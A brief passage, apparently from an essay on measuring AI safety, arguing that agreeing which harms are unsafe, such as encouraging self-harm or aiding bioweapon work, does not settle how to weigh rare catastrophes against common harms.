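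They could also disagree about the harms themselves. Almost everyone condemns both encouraging self-harm and helping to build a biological weapon, but the parent and the biosecurity specialist would give the two very different weights. Restricting the score to harms that almost everyone condemns settles what counts as unsafe, but not how much weight to give a rare catastrophe relative to a common harm.
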